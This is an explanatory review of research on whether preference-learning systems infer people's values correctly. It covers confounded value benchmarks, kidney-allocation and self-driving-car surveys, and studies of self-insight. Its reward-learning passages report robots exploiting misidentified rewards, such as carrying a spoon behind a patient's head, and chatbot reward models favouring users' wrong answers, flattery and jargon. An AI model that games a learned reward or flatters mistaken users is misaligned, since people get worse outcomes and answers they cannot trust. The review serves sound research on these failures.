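| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |
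| All models | 30% | 25% | 33% |

Reasoning made the predictions less faithful to the value, apparently because the models' explanations often focused on the surface features. But each explanation was only about 50 words long, so the result may not apply to newer models that reason at length before answering.

The rate also depended on the value. It was 51% for tradition and 42% for universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), and lowest for honesty and self-improvement. The models were more likely to follow values that they rated as uncommon or distinctive. This may be because an unusual value stands out more as an explanation, but the analysis was exploratory and shows only a correlation.

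### Is following the surface feature a mistake?

The 30% result measures what the models assume when choices are ambiguous. It doesn't mean that they were wrong 70% of the time, because the examples fit a user who wants frequent updates just as well as one who wants to avoid harm. The researchers decided that the value, avoiding harm, was the real reason. If they had chosen the updates instead, the same answers would have been right 70% of the time. A program that gave the two explanations equal credit would follow the value in half the cases, so the models lean towards surface features.

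Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe perfect confounding as a worst case that may not reflect how values and surface features occur together in real life. They also accept that predicting the value-aligned choice isn't always reasonable, because values are subtler than surface features and don't always guide choices. They suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw rates.

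The surface reading can be sensible. In the legal example, an observer could reasonably conclude that the user likes to be kept informed, because frequent and rare updates are easy to tell apart, while avoiding harm and correcting mistakes are similar aims. One of the examples also presents the updates as a way to prevent problems, so the supposedly shallow feature partly serves the value.

Even with explicit instructions about what should count, the models followed the value only 33% of the time. They could recognise the values, since they picked the matching option 95% of the time when the researchers told them which value a user preferred, compared with 91% for people. But they struggled to work out the value from examples when nobody named it. It is unclear whether people would do better, because the researchers didn't give them the separating questions.

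The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on 2026 models. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that this error can occur than of how often current systems make it.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong goal

The Deep Value Benchmark confounds its attributes on purpose, but confounding arose by accident in an earlier study, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022). The study used simulated robots on three tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. Each task had a true reward function, a formula for how well the robot was doing. The researchers generated many attempts of varying quality and used this formula to label the better attempt in each pair.

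They then trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on 52,326 such comparisons for each task. The model was given all the information needed to compute the true reward, and it predicted held-out comparisons very well. Finally, they trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true one.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
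|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In most attempts at the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front, so moving it closer to the mouth and moving it further forward were nearly the same thing. The reward model credited the forward movement, and the robot learned to carry the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast-moving joints were slightly more common in good attempts, and the robot learned to spin its arm.

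In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad behaviour than for the successful robot's behaviour, so poor training of the robots can't explain these failures. In the reaching task, the spinning arm scored 45.0 points on the learned reward and the successful one scored 3.4.

Tien and colleagues also studied what makes such errors worse, and two of their experiments correspond to explanations for why someone might reject an inferred profile. In one, they made the simulated preferences noisy, for example by reversing one label in ten. The reward models' test accuracy stayed high, but the robots' performance dropped sharply. One reward model with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%.

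In the other experiment, the real reason for the preferences was hidden from the reward model. When the reward model for feeding had no data on the food, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had that data. A value profile with a missing attribute can fail in the same way.

High accuracy on similar choices is therefore weak evidence against someone who rejects their profile. However, the problem is worse for the robots than it would be for a profile on a results page. Training pushed the robots towards behaviour that was rare in the original comparisons, where the learned reward was least reliable, and a profile that nobody acts on doesn't create that pressure.

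*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error "reward confusion" and compares it to a known failure in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always on the right during training, so agents could learn to run right instead of to get the coin. The comparison isn't exact, because the CoinRun agents received the true reward during training, while a preference-learning system has to infer it.

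Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) show in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that the form of the data also affects which attribute is taken to explain a preference. They simulated a robot handling two cubes, where the preferred attempt always involved the larger one. During training, the larger cube in each task was always the same colour. They then swapped the colours.

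When a standard Bradley–Terry model was given numerical descriptions of the scene, its accuracy at judging which attempt to pick up a cube was better fell from 98% to 54%. For pushing a cube, its accuracy was still 99%. With images as input, accuracy after the swap ranged from 5% to 61% across four tasks. The model that scored 5% had almost entirely learned to judge by colour instead of size.

The training preferences followed the same rule in every case, so the difference must have come from the input and the task. Increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task improved the standard methods only marginally, while adding a stated reason to the comparisons helped considerably more.

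### Surface features in chatbot reward models

Reward models for chatbots learn from real people, whose true preferences nobody has set in advance. Researchers can still test for spurious features, which often appear in preferred answers but aren't the reason people prefer them. They can use questions that have a correct answer, or change a single feature of an answer and see whether the reward model responds differently from people.

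In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took the first approach with five reward models, including some of the best available. They took questions on which a model gave the correct answer its highest score, and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Changing the correct answer's position in a list shifted results by 2% to 28%.

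Their findings on length show that a correction can go too far. The researchers took correct solutions to school maths problems, averaging about 170 words, and padded them to about 480. An older reward model scored the padded solutions higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to avoid this bias, penalised them so heavily that short wrong answers often outscored long correct ones.

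Fein and colleagues reduced the effects of length, hedging and position by finding and removing the direction in a model's internal representation that corresponded to each feature. The method didn't work for agreement with the user. Every reduction in agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had some other drawback. Inside the model, agreement with the user was too closely tied to useful signals about quality to be removed on its own.

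Many choices have no correct answer, so the only standard for them is what people prefer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add one feature, then rewrite it again without the feature, so that both versions were rewrites. For each feature, they compared 100 pairs and took the majority vote of three people as the human preference.

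Across the five features, the preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models among them disagreed with it more than 50% of the time on vagueness and jargon, but only about 15% of the time on lists. Models favoured the structured version 89.5% of the time, more strongly than they favoured longer answers, but people mostly liked the lists too. A large weight on a surface feature therefore isn't always a misattribution, and someone whose profile includes "prefers lists" may agree with it.

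The researchers traced some of these biases to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer used a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. In the controlled pairs, however, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's. Plausibly, jargon often appears in knowledgeable answers, and the reward models learned to reward jargon instead of knowledge. Training on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost reduced the models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

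Benchmarks for reward models can have the same problem. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for surface features that predict the labels in RewardBench2, a widely used set of preference comparisons. In the safety section, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly whenever they appeared. Length predicted the label even in a section designed to have neutral labels. But in a section on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features was a significant predictor. A reward model that relies on such shortcuts can score well for the wrong reasons, much as a value profile can when it is tested on choices from the same quiz.

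Some researchers try to separate the real reasons for people's preferences from spurious ones during training. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, divide a reward model's internal representation into two parts. Only the first part can affect the reward, and training removes from the second part anything that predicts preferences. They report that this made the rewards less sensitive to length and flattery. But the method still learns what matters from people's choices. If the better answer were always the longer one, length would predict those choices as well as quality did, and the method would have no basis for excluding it.

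Removing one bias at a time can also shift the error elsewhere. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that if developers penalise length, training may favour other features that go with high scores, most likely flattery and a confident tone. A value profile could go wrong in the same way. If a user rejects a preference for women and the system deletes that weight, it may then attribute the user's choices to some other trait the women happened to share, instead of to the green light.

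### From invented users to real ones

None of these experiments can show how often an individual's profile is wrong for this reason. The Deep Value Benchmark sets the confounding at 100%, while the studies of chatbot data measure it in comparisons pooled from many people. A researcher could check how often the recorded attributes went together in the questions one person answered, but that would miss any reason for a choice that wasn't recorded as an attribute.

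The experiments also can't show whether people would notice the error, because an invented user never sees their profile. A real client who always chose the legal assistant with frequent updates might accept "values frequent updates" as a fair description, even if they were only trying to avoid harm. If people often accept wrong traits, counting rejections will underestimate the number of misattributions.

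## Experiments that change the answers people can give

Real people, unlike invented users, may want to give an answer that a forced choice rules out. The simplest way to find out how often this happens is to ask two groups the same questions and offer only one group an extra answer.

### Equal treatment as a third answer

The psychologists Bigman and Gray tried this with self-driving cars. Their first study had 2,352 participants in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly resembled each country's population. Participants answered eight questions, one for each Moral Machine dimension except humans versus pets. On age, 1,129 participants had to say whether a car should kill elderly people to save children or kill children to save elderly people. The other 1,223 could also answer that the car should treat the lives of both groups equally.

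When people had to choose, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results, and 87.7% saved women over men. When equal treatment was also an option, 97.9% chose it. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

People were assigned to the two versions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views. Only 2.1% of the people given the third option wanted the car to favour either sex. If the same was true of the group forced to choose, at least 85.6% of that group preferred equal treatment but chose to save the women. A profile that described these people as valuing women's lives more would be wrong, even though it matched their answers.

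If the people who favoured equal treatment had answered at random, they would have spared women only about half the time. Nearly all of them spared women, and the experiment can't show whether they would call what swayed them a harmless tie-breaker or a bias. Bigman and Gray worry about bias, and imagine a quiz that makes people choose between black and white pedestrians. The results might well reveal racial prejudice, but that wouldn't mean people want racist cars on the road.

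### The dispute over wording

In a published reply, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the word "kill" appears in the first two answers but not in the third, which makes the third more attractive. They suggested it would be just as accurate to say the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", but they reported no test of that wording.

Bigman and Gray's second study, with 843 Americans, had worded the third answer less flatteringly, saying that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted to spare people who obey the law over people who break it. Bigman and Gray considered this the only substantial change from the first study, whereas Awad and colleagues noted that support for equality had fallen by 16 to 27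 percentage points on half the questions. The wording probably explains much of the drop, but perhaps not all, because the second study also used a different online panel and had no British participants.

Awad and colleagues also objected that Bigman and Gray had asked about general policies, one feature at a time, while the Moral Machine makes people trade features off against each other. This difference matters for features that people want a car to consider. Someone may want a car both to save more lives and to spare the law-abiding, and only a trade-off can show which they put first. The difference matters less for features that people want a car to ignore, since a feature with no weight should lose to any other.

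The reply adds that Moral Machine users who thought cars should ignore age could have ignored it themselves, because every scenario gave them another basis for deciding. If millions had done so, the age effect would have disappeared. This is a fair defence of the averages, but not of an individual profile based on two age questions.

In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives and whether the car would have to swerve. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9%, but this result is weaker than it looks because the question was itself a forced choice and grouped age with gender and status. People who wanted cars to spare children but ignore gender and status had no car that matched their view, and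 many may have picked the first.

The most consistent finding is that most people want cars to ignore gender, fitness and social status. It holds under the less flattering wording, and Moral Machine users who could set their own preferences on sliders also tended to choose equality on all three. The evidence on age is mixed, because about 80% chose equal treatment in the first study but slider users tended to favour the young. On lawfulness, the more popular answer depends on the wording. The lack of an equal-treatment option is therefore a good explanation when someone rejects "favours women", but a much less certain one when they reject "favours the law-abiding".

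### Choosing an outcome and endorsing a rule

Someone who would save the child in a particular crash may not want every car to do the same. Jaques writes that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy." If all cars swerved away from children and towards the elderly, children could safely run around a supermarket car park, but old people could no longer risk going shopping. If all cars spared pedestrians who cross legally at the expense of those who don't, jaywalking would in effect be punishable by death.

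The car park is an exaggeration, since cars would seldom face such a choice, but the argument doesn't depend on how often they would. A rule has consequences that no single crash reveals, such as who feels safe in public, and a person looking at one crash has no reason to think about them. Jaques suggests that leaving the remaining hard cases to chance may be the fairest rule.

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested whether people judge an act differently from the programming behind it. They asked 1,002 US adults about a runaway mine train that will kill four miners unless it is diverted onto a side track, where it will kill one. Each participant judged one of four agents: a repairman at the switch, a robot at the switch, the same robot with a note that the company's engineers had programmed it, or the engineers. For the engineers, the question was what they should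 program the robot to do.

| Agent | Diverting the train is permissible | The agent should choose to divert it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with engineers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Answers about what the agent should do differed clearly between the engineers and the robot, by 13.4 points. The difference between the engineers and the repairman was only 7.8 points, a gap that chance alone would produce about 6% of the time. Chen and Xie suggest that people may object either to turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, which is close to Jaques's argument, or to giving machines such decisions at all.

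Responses to the robot with the note make the first explanation less convincing. People in that group judged a single act, yet mentioning the engineers lowered support for diverting the train by 10.4 points. Asking about the programming itself lowered it by only 3 more points, so much of the effect may have little to do with rules. Since about two-thirds of participants wanted the engineers to program the robot to divert the train, most people's profiles would probably look the same whichever question they answered.

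The experiment gives clearer evidence of another gap, between what people say an agent should do and what they consider permissible. Of the 715 people who said the agent should divert the train, 89 (about one in eight) also said that doing so was impermissible. A forced choice would record all 715 only as favouring the sacrifice.

People can make individual choices that conflict with the rule they endorse, even after thinking carefully about both. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that questions about single cases can completely miss a value about the overall pattern. In a version of their example, a woman must divide two equal grants between her nephew and a stranger. She gives a weight of 0.9 to both of them getting something and 0.1 to helping her family.

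A survey asks a woman whether her nephew or a stranger should get the first of two grants. Fairness favours whichever of them won't get the second grant. She doesn't know who that will be, so the two possibilities cancel out and she picks her nephew out of a slight preference for family. She picks him for the second grant for the same reason. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to her answers represents her as caring only about family, and using it to allocate the grants would give both to her nephew. By her own values, that outcome scores 0.10, compared with 0.95 for one grant each.

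In Flanigan and Si's model, no number of these questions would reveal the 0.9. The proof assumes that people consider each case without favouring any particular assumption about how the others will turn out. A real person might remember that she just gave the first grant to her nephew, and so give the second to the stranger.

Equal treatment of men and women is also a value about the pattern of choices. It requires a car to act the same way in two crashes that differ only in which side the women are on, so a car can't violate it in a single crash. Someone could care a great deal about equal treatment, save the women in every separate question because of a slight preference, and truthfully reject the resulting profile. This would explain how most people could save women when forced to choose and still want cars to ignore gender, although Bigman and Gray's experiment didn't test this explanation.

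### Indifferent or torn

People who can't choose between two options may be indifferent, meaning that nothing important favours either, or torn, meaning that strong reasons favour each. Flanigan and Si give the example of a runaway trolley. Most people would be indifferent if it had to hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, but torn if it had to hit either their mother or a thousand strangers.

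Their model adds up the reasons for option A and the reasons for option B separately. Call the totals $a$ and $b$. The person is indifferent if there is too little at stake overall:

$$a + b < \tau_r$$

The person is torn if there is enough at stake but the two sides are too close, relative to the total:

$$|a - b| < \tau_\kappa\,(a + b)$$

Otherwise, they have a clear preference. The thresholds $\tau_r$ and $\tau_\kappa$ can differ between people, but the table uses 0.25 for both. As in the researchers' simulations, the difference between the totals is multiplied by ten before the Bradley–Terry formula is applied.

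| Reasons for A | Reasons for B | State | Chance of picking A under Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | Indifferent | 55% |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | Torn | 62% |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | Clear preference | 98% |

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the totals, so it treats the first two rows in much the same way, as choices between options of nearly equal value. Someone in the second row's situation might find that description insulting.

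Philosophers call two options incomparable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. If the two were exactly equal, any improvement should make that option the better one. But someone who is torn between saving their mother and saving a thousand strangers will still be torn if there are a thousand and one. If both groups of strangers were exactly as important to them as their mother, the groups would be equally important to them, which they don't believe. No model that gives each option a single total can represent this person exactly.

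Someone who is torn may also want an option they weren't given. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options to each of 307 two-option dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept something important from both sides, and the other changed the terms of the problem, for example by bringing in someone the original options left out. Five people judged each dilemma, and the majority choice was one of the added options about 61% of the time.

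The values behind people's choices also shifted. In the dilemmas about AI systems, the share of choices expressing protection fell by 3.9 points and the share expressing freedom rose by 4.5. The changes are modest, and a language model did the labelling. Choi and colleagues also caution that they had few participants and that their instructions, which stressed feasibility and resolving the conflict, may have favoured the added options. Even so, people often wanted neither of the original two options.

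### What undecided people do when they have to choose

Researchers who offer a "can't decide" answer often treat it as a tie, either dropping it or counting it as half a vote for each side. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested both methods with 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient, and another 62 could also flip a coin.

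The second group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30%. If people who wanted the coin would have split evenly when forced to choose, the more popular patient should have won 77% of the forced group's votes. If they would have voted like everyone else, the figure should have been 89%. The actual figure was 83%, which suggests that people who would have chosen the coin picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they didn't have that option. The researchers' statistical test ruled out both assumptions, but it treats all the votes as independent even though each person cast 15 of them.

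In one of the McElfresh team's examples, two patients are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker when they were forced to choose, but most flipped a coin when they could. A model of their values trained on the forced answers would give a lot of weight to one drink a week.

People can also flip the coin for different reasons. In a larger study by the same team, 106 of 132 participants used it at least once in 40 comparisons. The researchers compared several explanations for each person, such as flipping when the patients seem about equally deserving or when both seem very deserving. No single explanation fitted everyone. But the researchers fitted each person's model to only 20 answers, so they could easily have assigned some people the wrong reason.

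Outside moral dilemmas, ties more often mean there is little difference between the options. On Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two chatbots, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties were most common between chatbots of similar quality. For pairs of chatbots whose other votes were almost evenly split, the median share of ties was 21.1%. Dropping ties makes the remaining preferences look stronger than they are.

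Language models are poor stand-ins for undecided people. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compared nine models from 2024 and 2025 with human participants on 14 kidney scenarios. People used the coin flip in nearly all scenarios, while the models almost always picked a patient. Replacing the coin flip with other third answers, including "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", made little difference.

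Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions, some of which were coin flips. The models began to choose the coin, but over 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a clear choice. They also missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which the person had flipped. This may be partly because the training examples described the patients and not the person deciding, so the models could not distinguish an indecisive participant from a decisive one. A system that uses such a model to fill in someone's missing answers would make that person look more certain than they are.

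Signs of indecision are common even when people have no way to report it. Flanigan and Si found them in 18 of 20 interviews from *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), though the interviewers had chosen questions they expected to be difficult.

To see how forced answers affect a profile, Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people with known weights on five features, using the thresholds of 0.25 from the table. The learning system assumed the Bradley–Terry model, which the simulated people followed whenever they had a clear preference. When they were indifferent or torn, they either tossed a coin, relied on the most important feature that could settle the question, or chose the candidate most like themselves.

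| How undecided people chose | Effect on the learned weights | Average loss in decision quality | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Errors in no consistent direction | 0.5% | 21% |
| Most important deciding feature | Top feature usually overrated | 1.1% | 17% |
| Candidate most like themselves | Usually biased towards their own features | 2.6% | 39% |

The last two columns compare the decisions that the learned weights would produce with the best possible ones. An average loss of 100% would mean always picking the worst candidate, and a worst-case loss of 100% would mean losing everything at stake in a decision. The average losses are small, so a developer who checked only typical decisions would see little wrong. But people who look at their profile see the weights, and the errors in those were 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. With the second strategy, the system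 overrated the most important feature for 38 of the 40 people, by an average of 0.13 when all five weights add up to 1. Someone whose weight on age was 0.50 but whose profile showed 0.63 would be right to say that the profile exaggerates how much age matters to them.

Flanigan and Si also let the simulated people say that they were undecided. In one comparison, with both thresholds at 0.4, the system using these answers needed about 25 questions to bring the total error in the weights below 0.05, on a scale where the maximum is 2. After 100 questions, its error was 0.014, compared with 0.34 for a system that dropped the undecided answers. Even when the simulated people had to choose an option and did so exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the error was 0.16.

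An undecided answer narrows down the possible weights because it shows that the reasons on each side are either weak or closely matched. Letting people say which of the two it was made almost no difference to the speed of learning. But people may still want their profile to record that they found a choice agonising.

The size of these gains depends on favourable assumptions. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random noise, while real people might use the option to avoid effort or responsibility. The system also selected the most informative question at each step, and Flanigan and Si note that the gains might be smaller with randomly chosen questions.

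## Studies that compare choices with people's own accounts

People's descriptions of their priorities don't always match their choices. Psychologists were measuring this gap long before preference-learning systems existed. Most of their studies concern judgments that can turn out right or wrong, such as whether it will rain or whether a job candidate will do well. More recent studies apply similar methods to kidney allocation and chatbot answers.

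### Recovering weights from judgments

In judgment analysis, a person (the judge) rates a long series of cases that differ on several attributes. A researcher then looks for the weights that best reproduce the ratings:

$$Y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k + e$$

Here $Y$ is the judge's rating of a case, the $x$s are the case's attributes, the $w$s are the fitted weights, and $e$ is the part of the rating that the weighted attributes don't account for. The researcher also asks the judge how much each attribute counted. Self-insight is how well the weights the judge reports match the fitted ones.

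*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes self-insight in such studies as real but partial, and dependent on how researchers measure it. It bases this on work by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein from 1971 and on *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992). *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) explains that the test compares two reconstructions of a person's judgment policy, the one a statistician infers and the one the person describes. An error in either can look like poor self-insight.

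One source of error is that judges are inconsistent. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled almost 320,000 judgments from 259 tasks. On average, judges' ratings correlated 0.80 with the ratings predicted by their own fitted weights. The journal version (2008) reached the same broad conclusions from a slightly different set of 249 tasks. These correlations don't measure self-insight, but the inconsistency limits how precisely anyone can recover a judge's weights.

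Suppose a judge of average consistency has perfect self-insight. Their true standardized weights on three unrelated attributes are 0.55, 0.45 and 0.37, and they correctly report that the first attribute matters most. If the rest of each rating is random noise, weights fitted to 88 judgments, the average in these tasks, would still rank the second attribute above the first about 14% of the time. With 25 judgments, this would happen about 30% of the time, and a quarter of the tasks had 25 or fewer. The judge would then seem to lack self-insight, even though the error was in the fitted weights.

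*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* criticises earlier reviews of this research for not properly correcting for measurement error, among other problems.

Karelaia and Hogarth's results suggest that much of the unexplained part of a rating is error, though some of it could reflect a subtle rule that no set of weights can express. Judges' ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the right answers, but the weights fitted to those ratings, applied with perfect consistency, would have reached 0.64. Moral choices can't be checked this way, because there is no agreed right answer to compare them with.

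### Recognising one's own weights

People might recognise a correct profile even if they couldn't have written it. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from sets that also included their colleagues' policies. Some policies were ones the doctors had stated, and others were ones the researchers had fitted to their prescribing. The doctors were no better at identifying their stated policies than their fitted ones.

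The study included so few doctors that it could have missed a modest difference. But if people find their own stated policy as hard to recognise as a fitted one, their failure to recognise a fitted profile is weak evidence that the profile is wrong.

Researchers have also shown judges their fitted weights to try to improve their judgment. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that this made the judges more accurate. Telling judges how the attributes were related to the right answer helped more.

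As Chen and colleagues summarise it, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson proposed in 1977 that people misreport their reasons because they have limited access to the causes of their judgments and rely on plausible theories about what should have mattered. Their reports are accurate when the theory is right but inaccurate when the real influence isn't obvious, and people can even explain choices they never made.

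If this is correct, a denial is less reliable when it concerns an influence that people rarely think about. Someone who denies preferring answers with headings may never have considered that headings could sway them. But a stated reason can be accurate without identifying the cause. A person who chose an answer "because it was helpful" may be describing their impression correctly, even if the answer's length created that impression.

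### The same kidney choices on different days

A person's account can also differ from their profile because their choices vary from day to day. In the larger of the two kidney experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, only five of the 52 people analysed answered every repeated pair the same way each time.

Participants don't seem to have changed their answers out of haste. On pairs that divided people, they took a median of eight seconds over answers that departed from their usual choice and six seconds over other answers. Complexity doesn't explain the changes well either. People almost never changed their answer to one easy pair, even though it differed on all five attributes, as the three divisive pairs did.

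The best predictor of how consistently a person answered was how close the two patients were in that person's own estimation. The researchers fitted Bradley–Terry weights to each person's choices, put everyone's weights on the same scale, and calculated the gap between the two patients' totals. On the divisive pairs, people with larger gaps gave more consistent answers, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

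The Bradley–Terry model predicts this even if a person's values never change. With a lead of 2, the model predicts the usual answer 88% of the time, which is about the rate on the divisive pairs. Someone can therefore contradict an earlier choice without changing their mind about anything in the profile.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session of about 60 choices and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger experiment, two models of the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs on average, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. People's choices thus seemed to resemble their own earlier choices only slightly more than they resembled other people's.

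The comparison probably understates how consistent people are. The researchers compared different people using models based on all of each person's sessions, but compared each person with themselves using models based on single sessions, which were noisier.

To see how much of the disagreement came from fitting the models, the researchers simulated a judge who always followed the same rule. Models fitted to this judge's sessions agreed only 88.6% of the time, so there was still more than half as much disagreement as in the real sessions.

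Boerstler and colleagues took the remaining gap as evidence that real people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the simulated judge never chose at random. People with fixed weights and some randomness in their choices would also produce less agreement than this judge, so the gap doesn't show that anyone's values changed.

### Change, noise and unused priorities

In a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues tried to distinguish change from noise in the answers of 404 people. Each person had completed at least three sessions of 60 choices between kidney patients. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, and people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair.

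The researchers divided people by how stable their answers and fitted models were. The 147 people above the median on both tended to rely more and more on their most important attribute as the sessions went on. The 153 below it on both used more attributes and kept changing how much each one counted. A Bradley–Terry-style model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the second group than for the first.

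Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the choices why people changed. Someone who starts using fewer attributes may have worked out what they care about, or may be tired. A system should adopt the later profile in the first case and probably keep the earlier one in the second. If the person rejects the later profile, their explanation could help the system distinguish between the two.

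People who finished all five sessions also rated how much each attribute had influenced them. The gap between these ratings and the importance estimated from their choices was widest among those with the most stable answers. They based their choices on few attributes but reported that many mattered. The difference between groups was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and it didn't appear when people ranked the attributes instead of scoring them.

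The rule that Boerstler and colleagues gave their simulated judge suggests an explanation other than these people not knowing themselves. The judge favours the patient who has waited longer. If both have waited equally long, the judge compares elderly dependents, then years of life gained, then obesity, then working hours. If each attribute takes its possible values equally often and independently of the others, waiting time settles 75% of choices, dependents 19%, years of life 5%, and the last two attributes about 1% between them.

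A person who followed this rule could truthfully say that all five attributes matter to them. Fitted importance would still be concentrated on waiting time, because the other attributes rarely decided a choice. The person's ranking could match the fitted ranking even though their scores didn't, which is consistent with the pattern Keswani and colleagues found. A profile that lists dependents as having low importance could therefore summarize someone's choices correctly but describe their values poorly.

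### Reasoning that fixed weights miss

Interviews show that some people reason roughly like this. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, researchers interviewed 20 people in the US about which patient attributes should matter, then asked them to explain which patient they chose in each of three pairs. One participant first compared years of life gained and considered dependents only if the years were close.

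Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise gave unequal weight to equal increases in an attribute. Some, for example, cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One participant, comparing one child losing a parent with two children losing a parent, said that "the suffering is enormous in both situations." Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

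A model with one weight per dependent can't represent the first of these views. Suppose someone gives a weight of 2 to having any dependents and no extra weight to having more than one. They will choose a patient with one dependent over a patient with none 88% of the time, but will choose at random between patients with one and two. If comparisons of none with one, one with two, and none with two are equally common, the best single weight is about 0.9 per dependent. The model predicts that the person will favour the patient with more dependents 71% of the time, both when the choice is between none and one and when it is between one and two. The person would be right to reject a profile that lists each additional dependent as something they value.

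The importance of one attribute could also depend on another. Two participants thought that child dependents mattered only if the children or the patient were young. Another participant gave waiting time more weight in the third pair than in the second, because the third pair's patients were more alike in other ways, so no fixed weight could describe both decisions.

The same attribute could also matter for different reasons. Some participants considered a patient's drinking because it might predict whether the patient would look after the new kidney, while others wanted to hold people responsible for past behaviour. Both groups might make the same choices and receive the same weight on alcohol. But a participant thinking about the patient's future health could reasonably reject a profile that described them as wanting to punish drinkers.

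Four of the 20 changed their opinion about an attribute as they talked. One began to consider how many hours a patient could work "even though I said that shouldn't matter," because working hours seemed to indicate quality of life. This person's later reasoning conflicts with their first statement, but they may have formed the new view during the interview rather than revealed a preference they already had.

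Many participants thought that assigning weights to attributes best described how they decided, but they could give only relative weights, not exact ones. Some also confused describing their own strategy with recommending a policy. People asked to check a list of numerical weights may have the same difficulties.

The interviews are better evidence that people give such reasons than that the reasons caused their choices. Nisbett and Wilson's argument also applies to spoken explanations, and three choices per person are too few to test whether a threshold or a change of weights would predict the next one. But the reasons are specific enough to suggest questions that could distinguish between possible explanations. For example, if someone claims to consider only whether a patient has dependents, not how many, a researcher could give them a series of choices between patients with one dependent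 and patients with two.

### When the label and the measure don't match

A trait's label can also be too abstract to compare directly with a person's choices. Chen and colleagues studied this in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first rated how important seven attributes of chatbot answers were to them, including safety, creativity and being factual. They then held several conversations and rated every answer from 1 to 100. Each conversation began with up to four chatbots answering the same message. The analysis covered 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from 21 language models.

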